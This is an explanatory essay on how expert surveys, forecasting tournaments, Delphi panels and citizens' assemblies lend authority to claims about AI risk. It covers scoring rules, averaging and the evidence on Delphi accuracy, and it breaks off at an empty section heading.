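# Legitimacy through process in AI safety: expert elicitation, Delphi panels, citizens' assemblies and participatory foresight

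## How a process can lend authority to a conclusion

Legitimacy through process is the idea that people can have reason to accept a conclusion because of how others reached it, as with a jury's verdict or an election result. In AI safety, researchers and governments rely heavily on this idea because many of the field's largest claims concern events that have not happened and may never happen. They survey experts, run forecasting tournaments, convene panels of citizens and write scenarios together, and they often present the process itself as a reason to take the result seriously.

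Reliance on process starts with a shortage of evidence. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Robust observations already exist for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but the evidence for risks that may arise from future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. For the years up to 2030, the report draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD.

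Waiting does not always settle such a claim either. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent, and none occurs. That is the most likely outcome whether the true chance was 10 per cent or one in a million. So readers tend to judge the claim by where it came from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by late 2030 if nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. According to a footnote, the figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The abstract gives the figures without that caution.

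A conclusion has *warranted authority* when the process behind it makes it more likely to be correct, or gives those affected a sound reason to accept it. It has *rhetorical authority* when mentioning the process makes it more persuasive, whether or not the process supports it. The words "272 international experts" may carry some of each. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the difference. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence rather than defer to the number. They think that people debating AI have forgotten this, and that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves".

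### The kinds of process

*Expert elicitation* is the broadest term, covering any structured way of obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from specialists. The simplest version is a survey. Organisers ask many specialists the same questions separately, then publish the spread of answers and an average.

In a *forecasting tournament*, participants put probabilities on specific future events, and organisers score the forecasts as outcomes become known. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament on existential and catastrophic risk that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants went through four stages of deliberation. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The usual standard for such a record is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities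 match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20 per cent chance, about a fifth of them happen.

A *Delphi panel* is a group of experts who answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, asking how probable and severe each harm was, who was most vulnerable to it and who bore most responsibility for dealing with it. Anonymity should make experts less likely to defer to senior colleagues or the majority. Repeating the questions lets them drop disagreements that came only from misreading a definition. The panel produces a set of estimates or a ranking, with written reasons.

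A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They are chosen by stratified lottery so that the group resembles the wider population. Organisers usually ask them what a government should do, and seldom what will happen. *Mini-public* is the general name for citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries, deliberative polls and similar bodies. Some scholars of democracy support using mini-publics for AI. The Social Science Research Council's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025) introduces a seven-part series of essays on the subject, which grew out of a workshop in Vancouver.

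An *alignment assembly* has a narrower purpose. Its organisers ask members of the public, often online, how AI systems should behave or who should govern them, and intend the answers to inform a developer's or government's decision.

In *participatory foresight*, experts, stakeholders or the public jointly explore possible futures through scenarios, exercises or policy Delphis (Delphi panels that map people's positions on a policy). They produce descriptions of several futures, often with ideas for how to respond, and need not assign a probability to any of them. The OECD's four AI scenarios, which range from stagnation to rapid acceleration, take this form.

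### Deserving acceptance and receiving it

*Normative legitimacy* concerns whether a decision deserves acceptance, while *perceived legitimacy*, the descriptive sense, concerns whether people accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when those who live under it believe that it is. Weber thought this belief could rest on long tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules. Someone who accepts an assembly's recommendation because the organisers followed proper rules shows something close to trust in legal rules. For the philosopher John Rawls, by contrast, legitimacy depends on whether the state's coercive power is justified, which widespread belief does not settle.

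The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two, holding that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs. This view is useful for assessing expert panels. A reader might trust a panel because she assumes its members are independent. If she then learned that a company had picked them to get a particular answer, the panel would fail by her own standards, even though she had sincerely trusted it.

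Good results do not guarantee acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which uses "legitimacy" in its sociological sense, gives social media as an example. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but still met a crisis of trust over why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on moderation. Abiri argues that such procedures can legitimate how a company moderates speech, but do not explain why the company should hold that power at all. He extends the point to AI developers who write "constitutions" for their models. A careful drafting process may improve the text without making the developer's right to impose it any less doubtful.

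### Input, throughput and output

Scholars of the European Union divide legitimacy more finely, by where it arises in the making of a decision. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) credits the first two types to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who took his terms from David Easton's systems theory. *Input legitimacy* comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. *Output legitimacy* comes from how well the resulting policy solves the problem. Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on the quality of the process in between: whether decision-makers are accountable, whether outsiders can see how they work, and whether the process is open to the groups with a stake in it.

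A town's decision to lower the speed limit outside a school has input legitimacy if residents elected the council and the council acted on what they asked for. It has throughput legitimacy if the council published its traffic counts, heard the drivers who objected and had to answer for its reasoning. It has output legitimacy if fewer children get hurt.

Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that even excellent procedure (throughput) cannot make up for bad results (output) or little participation (input), while bad procedure can cast doubt on both. Throughput differs in this respect from input and output, which scholars often assume can substitute for each other, so that good results excuse low participation and vice versa. Schmidt and Wood also call throughput indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term.

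The processes used on AI risk are in roughly that position. Nobody can yet observe the output of a Delphi panel on catastrophe, and no electorate chose its members, so its authority rests almost wholly on throughput. If Schmidt and Wood are right, flaws in the procedure can badly damage such a panel's legitimacy, but even a flawless procedure would not make it fully legitimate.

### Truth and fairness as grounds

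These categories rest on two grounds for accepting a conclusion. The epistemic ground is that the process tends to find the truth, and the procedural ground is that it treats the people affected fairly, whatever it concludes.

The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, is the best-known formal argument that a process can make its conclusion more likely to be correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Narayanan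 and Kapoor raise a related worry that most forecasters of AI catastrophe might share the same biases, in which case it is unclear why averaging their forecasts should help.

On the strictest proceduralist view, legitimacy depends only on whether the process was fair. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (Peter, 2008) defends a version that requires both political fairness and fairness in how people handle knowledge, but no outside standard of a good outcome. This has some appeal where people disagree deeply about what a good outcome would be. It is harder to apply to a claim about whether AI systems will help someone build a weapon, because the fairness of the process doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

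In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) tries to join the two grounds. He first argues that although some people know better than others what a state should do, this does not give them the right to command the rest, who may reasonably doubt that these are the people who know. His reply to such experts is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the mistaken inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

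Estlund thinks fairness alone cannot give a decision authority either. If democracy mattered only because it gives everyone an equal chance to affect the result, a coin toss would do as well and cost less. Hardly anyone would accept laws made by coin toss, so Estlund infers that people expect voting to bring at least more intelligence to a decision than chance does. Defenders of pure fairness can answer with the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that only democracy publicly treats people as equals.

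Estlund models the combined view on the criminal trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner whom a jury has properly convicted, even if the jailer correctly believes the verdict is wrong. The verdict binds because of the procedure that produced it, but the procedure has that force only because testimony, cross-examination and joint deliberation make juries fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent. In the general form of this view, which he calls *epistemic proceduralism*, a democratic decision is legitimate when it comes from a procedure that is better than random and the most reliable of those that every "qualified" point of view could accept. A belief in one race's right to rule, for example, does not qualify. To explain why anyone should obey, he adds that such an arrangement binds people as though they had consented if refusing consent would be wrong.

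A procedure's authority therefore depends heavily on how well it performs against its rivals. An earlier essay, Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, considers letting a randomly chosen citizen make each decision. This system is fair, and it is more likely than a coin toss to reach the right answer if most citizens are. Estlund concedes that he has no decisive argument against it, and that the case for voting depends on whether voting produces better answers.

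His theory applies only partly to AI risk, because it gives people reasons to comply with a decision but few reasons to believe it is correct. An outvoted citizen must obey the law but may still think it mistaken, and the same is true of a law on AI passed by a fair and reasonably competent procedure. An estimate that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance requires no compliance, so readers are free to doubt it. The procedure behind the estimate gives them reason to believe it only to the extent that the procedure is reliable.

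Even a reliable process may not give people good reason to accept every kind of conclusion. In the earlier essay Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement, of which 999 are known to be true. Someone draws a card saying that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund doubts that she now has very good reason to adopt that view, although the same odds would apparently be enough for a factual statement. The example is contestable, but it matters for a study such as the Delphi by Saeri and colleagues, which asked the same experts how likely each harm was and who bears responsibility for preventing it. A strong record of prediction would support their answers about likelihood much better than their answers about responsibility.

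### Two tests

Both grounds can be turned into tests of a particular process.

The *sensitivity test* is whether the process would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. A coin toss fails because it comes up heads as often in a safe world as in a dangerous one. A jury that convicts passes to the extent that the same jurors would have acquitted an innocent defendant. Nobody can run this comparison for AI catastrophe, so the evidence has to be indirect: how the same method did on questions whose answers are now known, whether estimates changed when new evidence arrived, and whether they also changed for reasons that should not matter. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the wording of their severity scale could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line, so their answer depends partly on how the scale is worded.

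A single probability can also hide how little evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that experts divide their confidence into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who says 25 per cent might mean 0.25, 0.75 and no ignorance. She might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, having scaled up the first two figures to total 1. A survey that records only the 25 per cent cannot distinguish between these answers.

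The test also applies to citizens' assemblies, but the relevant facts are different. If the question is how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, they include what people would want once they understood the options. A public with different values should have produced different recommendations, so the assembly fails the test if its briefing would have led almost any group to the same ones.

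The *acceptance test* is whether people, especially those who lose out, would have reason to accept the answer even if they disliked it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of restrictions on openly released AI models, which would burden particular companies and users in order to reduce a speculative risk. They argue that a government acting on a forecaster's probabilities must be able to explain those probabilities to the public. In their view, the forecaster's track record cannot replace that explanation, because AI catastrophe is too unlike anything that forecasters have been scored on. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a similar but broader objection to theories that value democracy for finding correct answers. She argues that these theories imply citizens should simply defer once someone has found the answer, even though citizens are owed a justification. Polling those who lose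 out does not settle whether a process passes the test, since people may reject a process they have good reason to accept, or accept one because they know little about it.

Accuracy and uptake are easier to measure than either of these. *Uptake* is a traceable change in a decision, rule or product that follows from a process's conclusion. Both are evidence about warrant, but both can mislead. A careless process is sometimes right by luck, and a careful one that gives an event a 20 per cent chance has made no error if the event occurs. A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence about very rare ones. Uptake can mislead because a minister may adopt a false conclusion that suits an existing policy, or shelve a sound one because it is expensive or arrives after the vote. A refusal to act is more telling when the body that commissioned the process had promised to respond. Participants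 gave their time because of that promise, and if it was empty, the people who lost out have less reason to accept the next process that body runs.

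## The view that authority must be earned by accurate forecasts

One way to test whether a process tends to be right is to record its predictions and compare them with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, who run the Forecasting Research Institute with Josh Rosenberg, hold that a panel deserves trust in proportion to how accurate its past predictions were, regardless of its members' titles.

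The view stems partly from a long-standing disappointment with experts. Armstrong (1981), in *How Expert Are the Experts?*, told business readers that firms were largely wasting the money they paid economists and stock analysts for predictions. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored a tournament in which Tetlock and his collaborators looked for better forecasters. They called the most accurate 2 per cent superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Few of these people had job titles that would have qualified them for an expert panel, but anyone could inspect their forecasting records.

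This view still leaves a role for specialists. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expect generalists with strong track records to forecast more accurately than specialists, but suspect that specialists are better at choosing which warning signs to ask about.

In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger also argues for putting numbers on these risks. Officials who hold a hearing on extinction from AI have already assumed that the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large. Published forecasts give them a starting point for debate, though Karger concedes that the experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong".

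### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why an expert's track record might matter more than a title. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree on a subject she cannot judge for herself. She can use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of the two (including their credentials), their interests or biases, and their past records.

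Most of these help only a little. A novice cannot check the technical premises of an argument. She may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, but the first may just be a better debater. Credentials show that earlier experts approved of someone, but those experts may not have been any good themselves. Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies funded by nonprofit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But a bias shared by a whole field is hard for an outsider to see.

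Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. She can use it even if she cannot judge claims in the field when they are made, because some become easy to check later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. A person who keeps making such claims correctly must have some knowledge or method that the novice lacks, especially if each question had many possible answers and guessing would rarely have worked. Once the novice has identified a few experts in this way, she can extend some trust to the people they train or recommend.

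### Scoring a probability

The most common rule for scoring probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and organisers average them over many questions. Some people, including Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, double the figures, so that the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

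The square is there to make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that an AI system has a 70 per cent chance of passing some test this year, and is deciding what probability *r* to report. The score she should expect is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²

which is lowest when *r* is 0.7. If she reports what she believes, she expects 0.21. Inflating the forecast to 90 per cent to sound confident raises that to 0.25, as does retreating to 50 per cent to sound cautious, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Without the square she would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which keeps falling as *r* rises, so her best move would be to claim certainty. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if, like the Brier score, it gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true beliefs.

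Some scholars would prefer a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, since underestimating could be much worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this because it would push forecasters to report more risk than they believe there is, and readers could no longer tell forecasts from advocacy. They think policymakers should instead account for the stakes when deciding what to do.

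The Brier score works less well on rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 0.01 per cent, and it happens, their scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, although the second forecaster thought it a hundred times less likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore recommend a logarithmic score for existential risks, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The two forecasters would then get −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who had called the event impossible would get minus infinity, which no later score could offset.

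However, a better formula cannot make up for a lack of events. Even if 100 independent events each have a true chance of 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent probability that none occurs, and a forecaster who said 0.01 per cent would then have a better record than one who said 1 per cent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20 and 80 per cent. He said nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

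### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Tournament organisers usually publish a group's average or median alongside individual forecasts, and they have a mathematical reason to. For any set of forecasts of a quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. It cannot be negative, so by this measure the mean forecast is never worse than the typical member's forecast, and it is better whenever the members disagree.

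Suppose three people forecast the score, out of 100, that an AI model will get on a test. They say 40, 50 and 60, and the model gets 80. Their squared errors are 1,600, 900 and 400, with a mean of 966.7. The variance of their forecasts is 66.7. Subtracting this variance from the mean squared error gives 900, the squared error of their average forecast, 50. Averaging helped only slightly because all three forecasts were too low, so their errors couldn't offset one another. The person who said 60 did much better than the average forecast, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

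More disagreement would not have made the group's forecast more accurate. If the forecasters had said 20, 50 and 80, the variance would have risen to 600, but the mean individual error would have risen to 1,500, leaving the group's error at 900 again. Adding a thousand more forecasters would not have helped either if their forecasts also centred on 50. Only people who erred in the opposite direction could have improved the average.

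Goldman uses probability theory to reach a similar conclusion about agreement. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false. A novice who began at even odds should move to 80 per cent on learning that this expert believes it. A second expert who is equally reliable and independent should move her to about 94 per cent. But if the second expert would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true, the novice should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Experts who read the same papers and attend the same workshops need not be complete reflectors, but a panel of 200 of them gives much less evidence than 200 independent judgements would.

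### When the outcome comes too late

Forecasts can be scored only against known outcomes, and for the most important AI forecasts these will come too late or never. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, a forecast about 2100 can be scored only after most of the people who might have used it have died. People might survive a loss of control over AI systems, but by then a forecast of it would be useless as a warning. Likewise, anyone who needs to decide before 2130 cannot check the prediction in Goldman's eclipse example. Tetlock, Karger and their colleagues have proposed several substitutes for known outcomes, each of which requires a further assumption.

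The simplest approach is to score people on near-term questions and give more weight to the long-range views of those who did well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can test forecasters' calibration directly on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose that experts choose clusters of early indicators, each closely related to the long-run danger but not to the others, so that every answer adds new information.

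Both versions assume that the near-term questions measure something that matters for the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly the connection between the two fades, or has an objective way to check that the experts picked good indicators. The best test so far is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. A reader therefore cannot use forecasters' accuracy to choose between high and low estimates, although the result does not show that the accurate forecasters were wrong about extinction.

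Near-term scores can also reward skills that have little to do with AI. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he put the chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics at 2 per cent by 2027 and 40 per cent by 2030. The 2027 figure was low mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so a proof published in 2026 could not count by the end of 2027. Mayland was right to take the rules into account, but a good score on that question would be little evidence of how well he understands what AI can do.

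Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome is not yet known. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. They can then score a forecast about 2100 within days. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if a forecaster expects the other team to be skilled and conscientious, her best guess at their answer will be her best guess at the truth.

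The game has more than one stable outcome. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They might all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research, if the prize is worth the effort, and if all three expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The last condition is hard to meet for AI risk, where careful people have reached very different answers.

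The paper's more formal model assumes that each forecaster receives an independent signal centred on the true value, so it excludes the shared bias that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

Private knowledge is another problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team will miss. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 per cent. That reasoning may hold for an obscure article in a foreign language, but it would not hold for unpublished results inside an AI company, which outsiders are unlikely to find however many of them search.

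In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the number of new Covid cases in India. One group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, and another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of accuracy the first two groups were indistinguishable, and both beat the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier-score group did slightly better. So rewarding people for matching a good panel can get as much effort from them as rewarding accuracy directly, at least over a few weeks and with plenty of data available.

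In a second study, which covered a longer period, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number of American deaths from Covid. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their combined forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021 if policy did not suddenly change. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020, which was within the range they had thought plausible, and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams' agreement on how to rank the policies did not prevent them from being much too optimistic about the epidemic.

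The remaining substitute is the *conditional question*, in which a forecaster estimates the chance of a distant event both if some nearer event happens and if it does not. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 20 per cent if AI systems pass a demanding programming test by 2030, and at 4 per cent if they fail. If she thinks a pass and a fail equally likely, her overall estimate today is 12 per cent, and in 2030 she should change it to 20 or 4 per cent, depending on the result. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock arrange such questions in trees and judge each branching point by an "evidence ratio", which is roughly the gap between the group's average forecasts on the two branches, divided by how much its members disagree within each branch. A question about AI's programming ability could have a high ratio, while one about whether the Red Sox win the World Series would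 have a ratio close to zero.

This approach assumes that people will revise their views as they said they would, and that some near-term event bears strongly enough on the long-run dispute to narrow it. The second assumption already looks doubtful. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that two groups were about 25 percentage points apart on AI risk, and that the best question about a near-term event would on average close only about one point of that gap.

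Answers to conditional questions are also easy to misread as evidence about a policy's effects. Someone may believe that mask mandates save lives and still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when an epidemic is bad. The same could be true of a treaty to pause AI development if governments would sign it only after a disaster. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. But the government will not do so, so nobody can score the answer against what happens, and the organisers have to use reciprocal scoring instead.

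### Whether the skill carries over

All these substitutes rely on people who have proved themselves on one kind of question to help with another. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI catastrophe is too unlike anything in a forecaster's record is one case of a more general philosophical objection. An astronomer's success in predicting past eclipses is good evidence about her prediction of the next one, because the same mechanics govern both, but it is no evidence about her predictions of earthquakes. A record therefore supports a new forecast only if the two belong to the same domain in some relevant sense, and it is hard to say whether next year's benchmark scores and human extinction do. Deciding this seems to require knowing how AI might cause extinction, which is what the novice hoped to learn from the expert.

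In the forecasters' defense, Karger and colleagues point out that superforecasters were well calibrated on elections, economic output, pandemics and even simulated societies, which suggests a general skill rather than just knowledge of one field. Specialists with no scored record also have to rely on skill gained elsewhere, and Mizrahi contends in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and have much the same biases. On this argument, a professorship is weaker evidence of good judgment about extinction than a superforecaster's record, which may itself be weak.

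The comparison has some force, but it can only rank the candidates. If all of them are poor guides to 2100, the best may still deserve very little trust, and a view that measures authority by record ought to accept that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock come close to accepting it. They acknowledge that a century of research has found it hard to transfer training even between subjects that differ only superficially, and they argue that their programme is worthwhile even if it improves foresight only one to five years ahead. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rosenberg concedes that identifying accurate forecasters on AI questions remains a big challenge.

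If authority comes from accuracy rather than credentials, there is no obvious reason why the forecaster has to be human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems will probably soon rank above superforecasters on part of the institute's benchmark. *Not So Fast* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, objects that the institute is comparing steadily improving machines with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. A good result can also depend on the test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that equalled superforecasters on the same benchmark but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from prediction markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave more accurate forecasts than the market alone.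 By the forecasters' own standard, the system had therefore earned some say, though the test covered questions that markets could settle.

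## The view that authority comes from structured agreement among experts

Tournaments and prediction markets reward people for accurately predicting answers that will eventually be known. When the answer will never be known, or won't be known soon enough, some researchers seek agreement among specialists instead and treat the view the group settles on as the best guide available. They usually use the Delphi panel, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force.

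### How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method aimed to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts", according to Dalkey and Helmer (1963) in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They had introduced the main idea, repeated questioning with feedback, ten years earlier. It caught on in the 1960s as companies and public agencies began planning further ahead. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, welcomed this as a move away from "haphazard intuitive gambles".

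*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), by the same Helmer under his full name, describes a version with four questionnaires. Each expert first answers alone. The organisers then report the interquartile range, which is the middle half of the answers, and invite anyone outside it to revise their answer or defend it. In many panels, they also pass on these defences without names and may ask for counterarguments in a later round. The group's answer is usually the median of the final round.

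In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) justified each feature of the method as a remedy for a fault of ordinary committees. The most talkative members tend to sway a meeting, although they are not especially well informed, and anonymity removes that advantage. Much of the talk serves personal or group interests, so the organisers control what members communicate to each other. Members also feel pressure to agree, so the organisers take the median of the answers, which lets dissenters keep theirs and still count towards the result.

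There is no standard stopping rule. Organisers may fix the number of rounds in advance, as Saeri and colleagues did, or continue until the answers stop changing. Either way, the panel may finish without agreeing. This is probably better than continuing until everyone agrees, which would favour the experts who are slowest to change their answers.

### Why agreement might count as evidence

Dalkey distinguished knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, from speculation, which has almost none, and called everything in between opinion. Officials usually have opinion to work with, and they cannot avoid using it. In his view, "judgement", "insight" and "wisdom" are mostly flattering names for opinion, and they come with no standards for telling good opinion from bad. A Delphi panel at least makes the opinions explicit and combines them by a known rule.

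It also makes the answer less dependent on whom the official happens to ask, since two experts with equally good credentials often disagree. When Dalkey drew pairs of groups at random from the same pool of people, larger groups gave more closely matching answers. He compared this to reproducibility in an experiment, but added that organisers in practice probably never choose small advisory groups at random from everyone qualified. Two panels from the same pool can also make the same mistake.

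Saeri and colleagues give a further reason, specific to AI risk, for preferring specialists to proven forecasters. Their panel had to distinguish 24 kinds of risk, from insecure software to collusion between AI systems, and they thought generalists lacked the technical knowledge to do so.

Dalkey also thought that panel members accept a Delphi result more readily than a consensus reached through discussion. He counted this as an advantage, but acknowledged that the method appeals partly because its systematic procedures lend the outcome "an air of objectivity" that "may or may not be spurious".

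### Whether revision brings a panel closer to the truth

Convergence alone cannot make a median more accurate. Suppose five experts estimate how many years will pass before AI reaches some milestone, and they say 4, 6, 10, 20 and 50. The median is 10. After seeing it, they all move halfway towards it, to 7, 8, 10, 15 and 30. The range has halved, from 46 years to 23, and the panel looks much more united, but the median is still 10 because no one's estimate crossed it.

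In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues ran a series of experiments in which they paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check. After one round of feedback, the group median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, became less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80.

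So feedback helped more often than it hurt, but the gains were small compared with the convergence. How far people moved depended partly on how far they were from the true answer, which suggests the process brought out some knowledge they had not used at first. It depended much more on how far they were from the median. Dalkey called these influences the pull of the true answer and the pull of the median.

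The improvement came partly from the fact that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than people who changed it. Suppose the true figure is 100, the half of the group that keeps its answers averages 90, and the other half averages 40. The group's average is 65. If the second half moves up to 55 after seeing that others disagree, the group's average rises to 72.5. The method works here because the better-informed people are also less likely to change their answers. On a question such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, the people who keep their answers may be the best informed or only the most committed to their views, and nobody can check which.

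In the first round of these experiments, groups whose members were further apart made larger errors on average, although the relationship was weak for any single question. Agreement among people who have not yet seen each other's answers is therefore some evidence of accuracy. After feedback, the answers converged more than the gain in accuracy justified, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". A panellist who moves to the median just because it is the median is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and her agreement adds no further evidence. The spread of first-round answers may therefore be a better guide to accuracy than the narrower spread of final answers.

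When Dalkey gave one group written reasons as feedback and another only the statistics, the first group did no better, although many people would expect the exchange of reasons to be the most valuable part of the process. This result may be weak evidence about specialists, because they have more to teach each other about AI than students have about telephones in Africa.

Delphi groups were more accurate than face-to-face discussion groups, though not decisively. In one small experiment, the Delphi groups were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a difference that chance could explain. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which Delphi groups forecast 16 economic indices and did better than groups that chose their own method on 13 of them and worse on 2.

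Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later comparisons in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and they warned that laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from the original in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive. These results give a modest reason to prefer a Delphi panel to a committee or a one-round survey, but they do not show how accurate any panel is on questions whose answers nobody can check.

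### Sackman's objections

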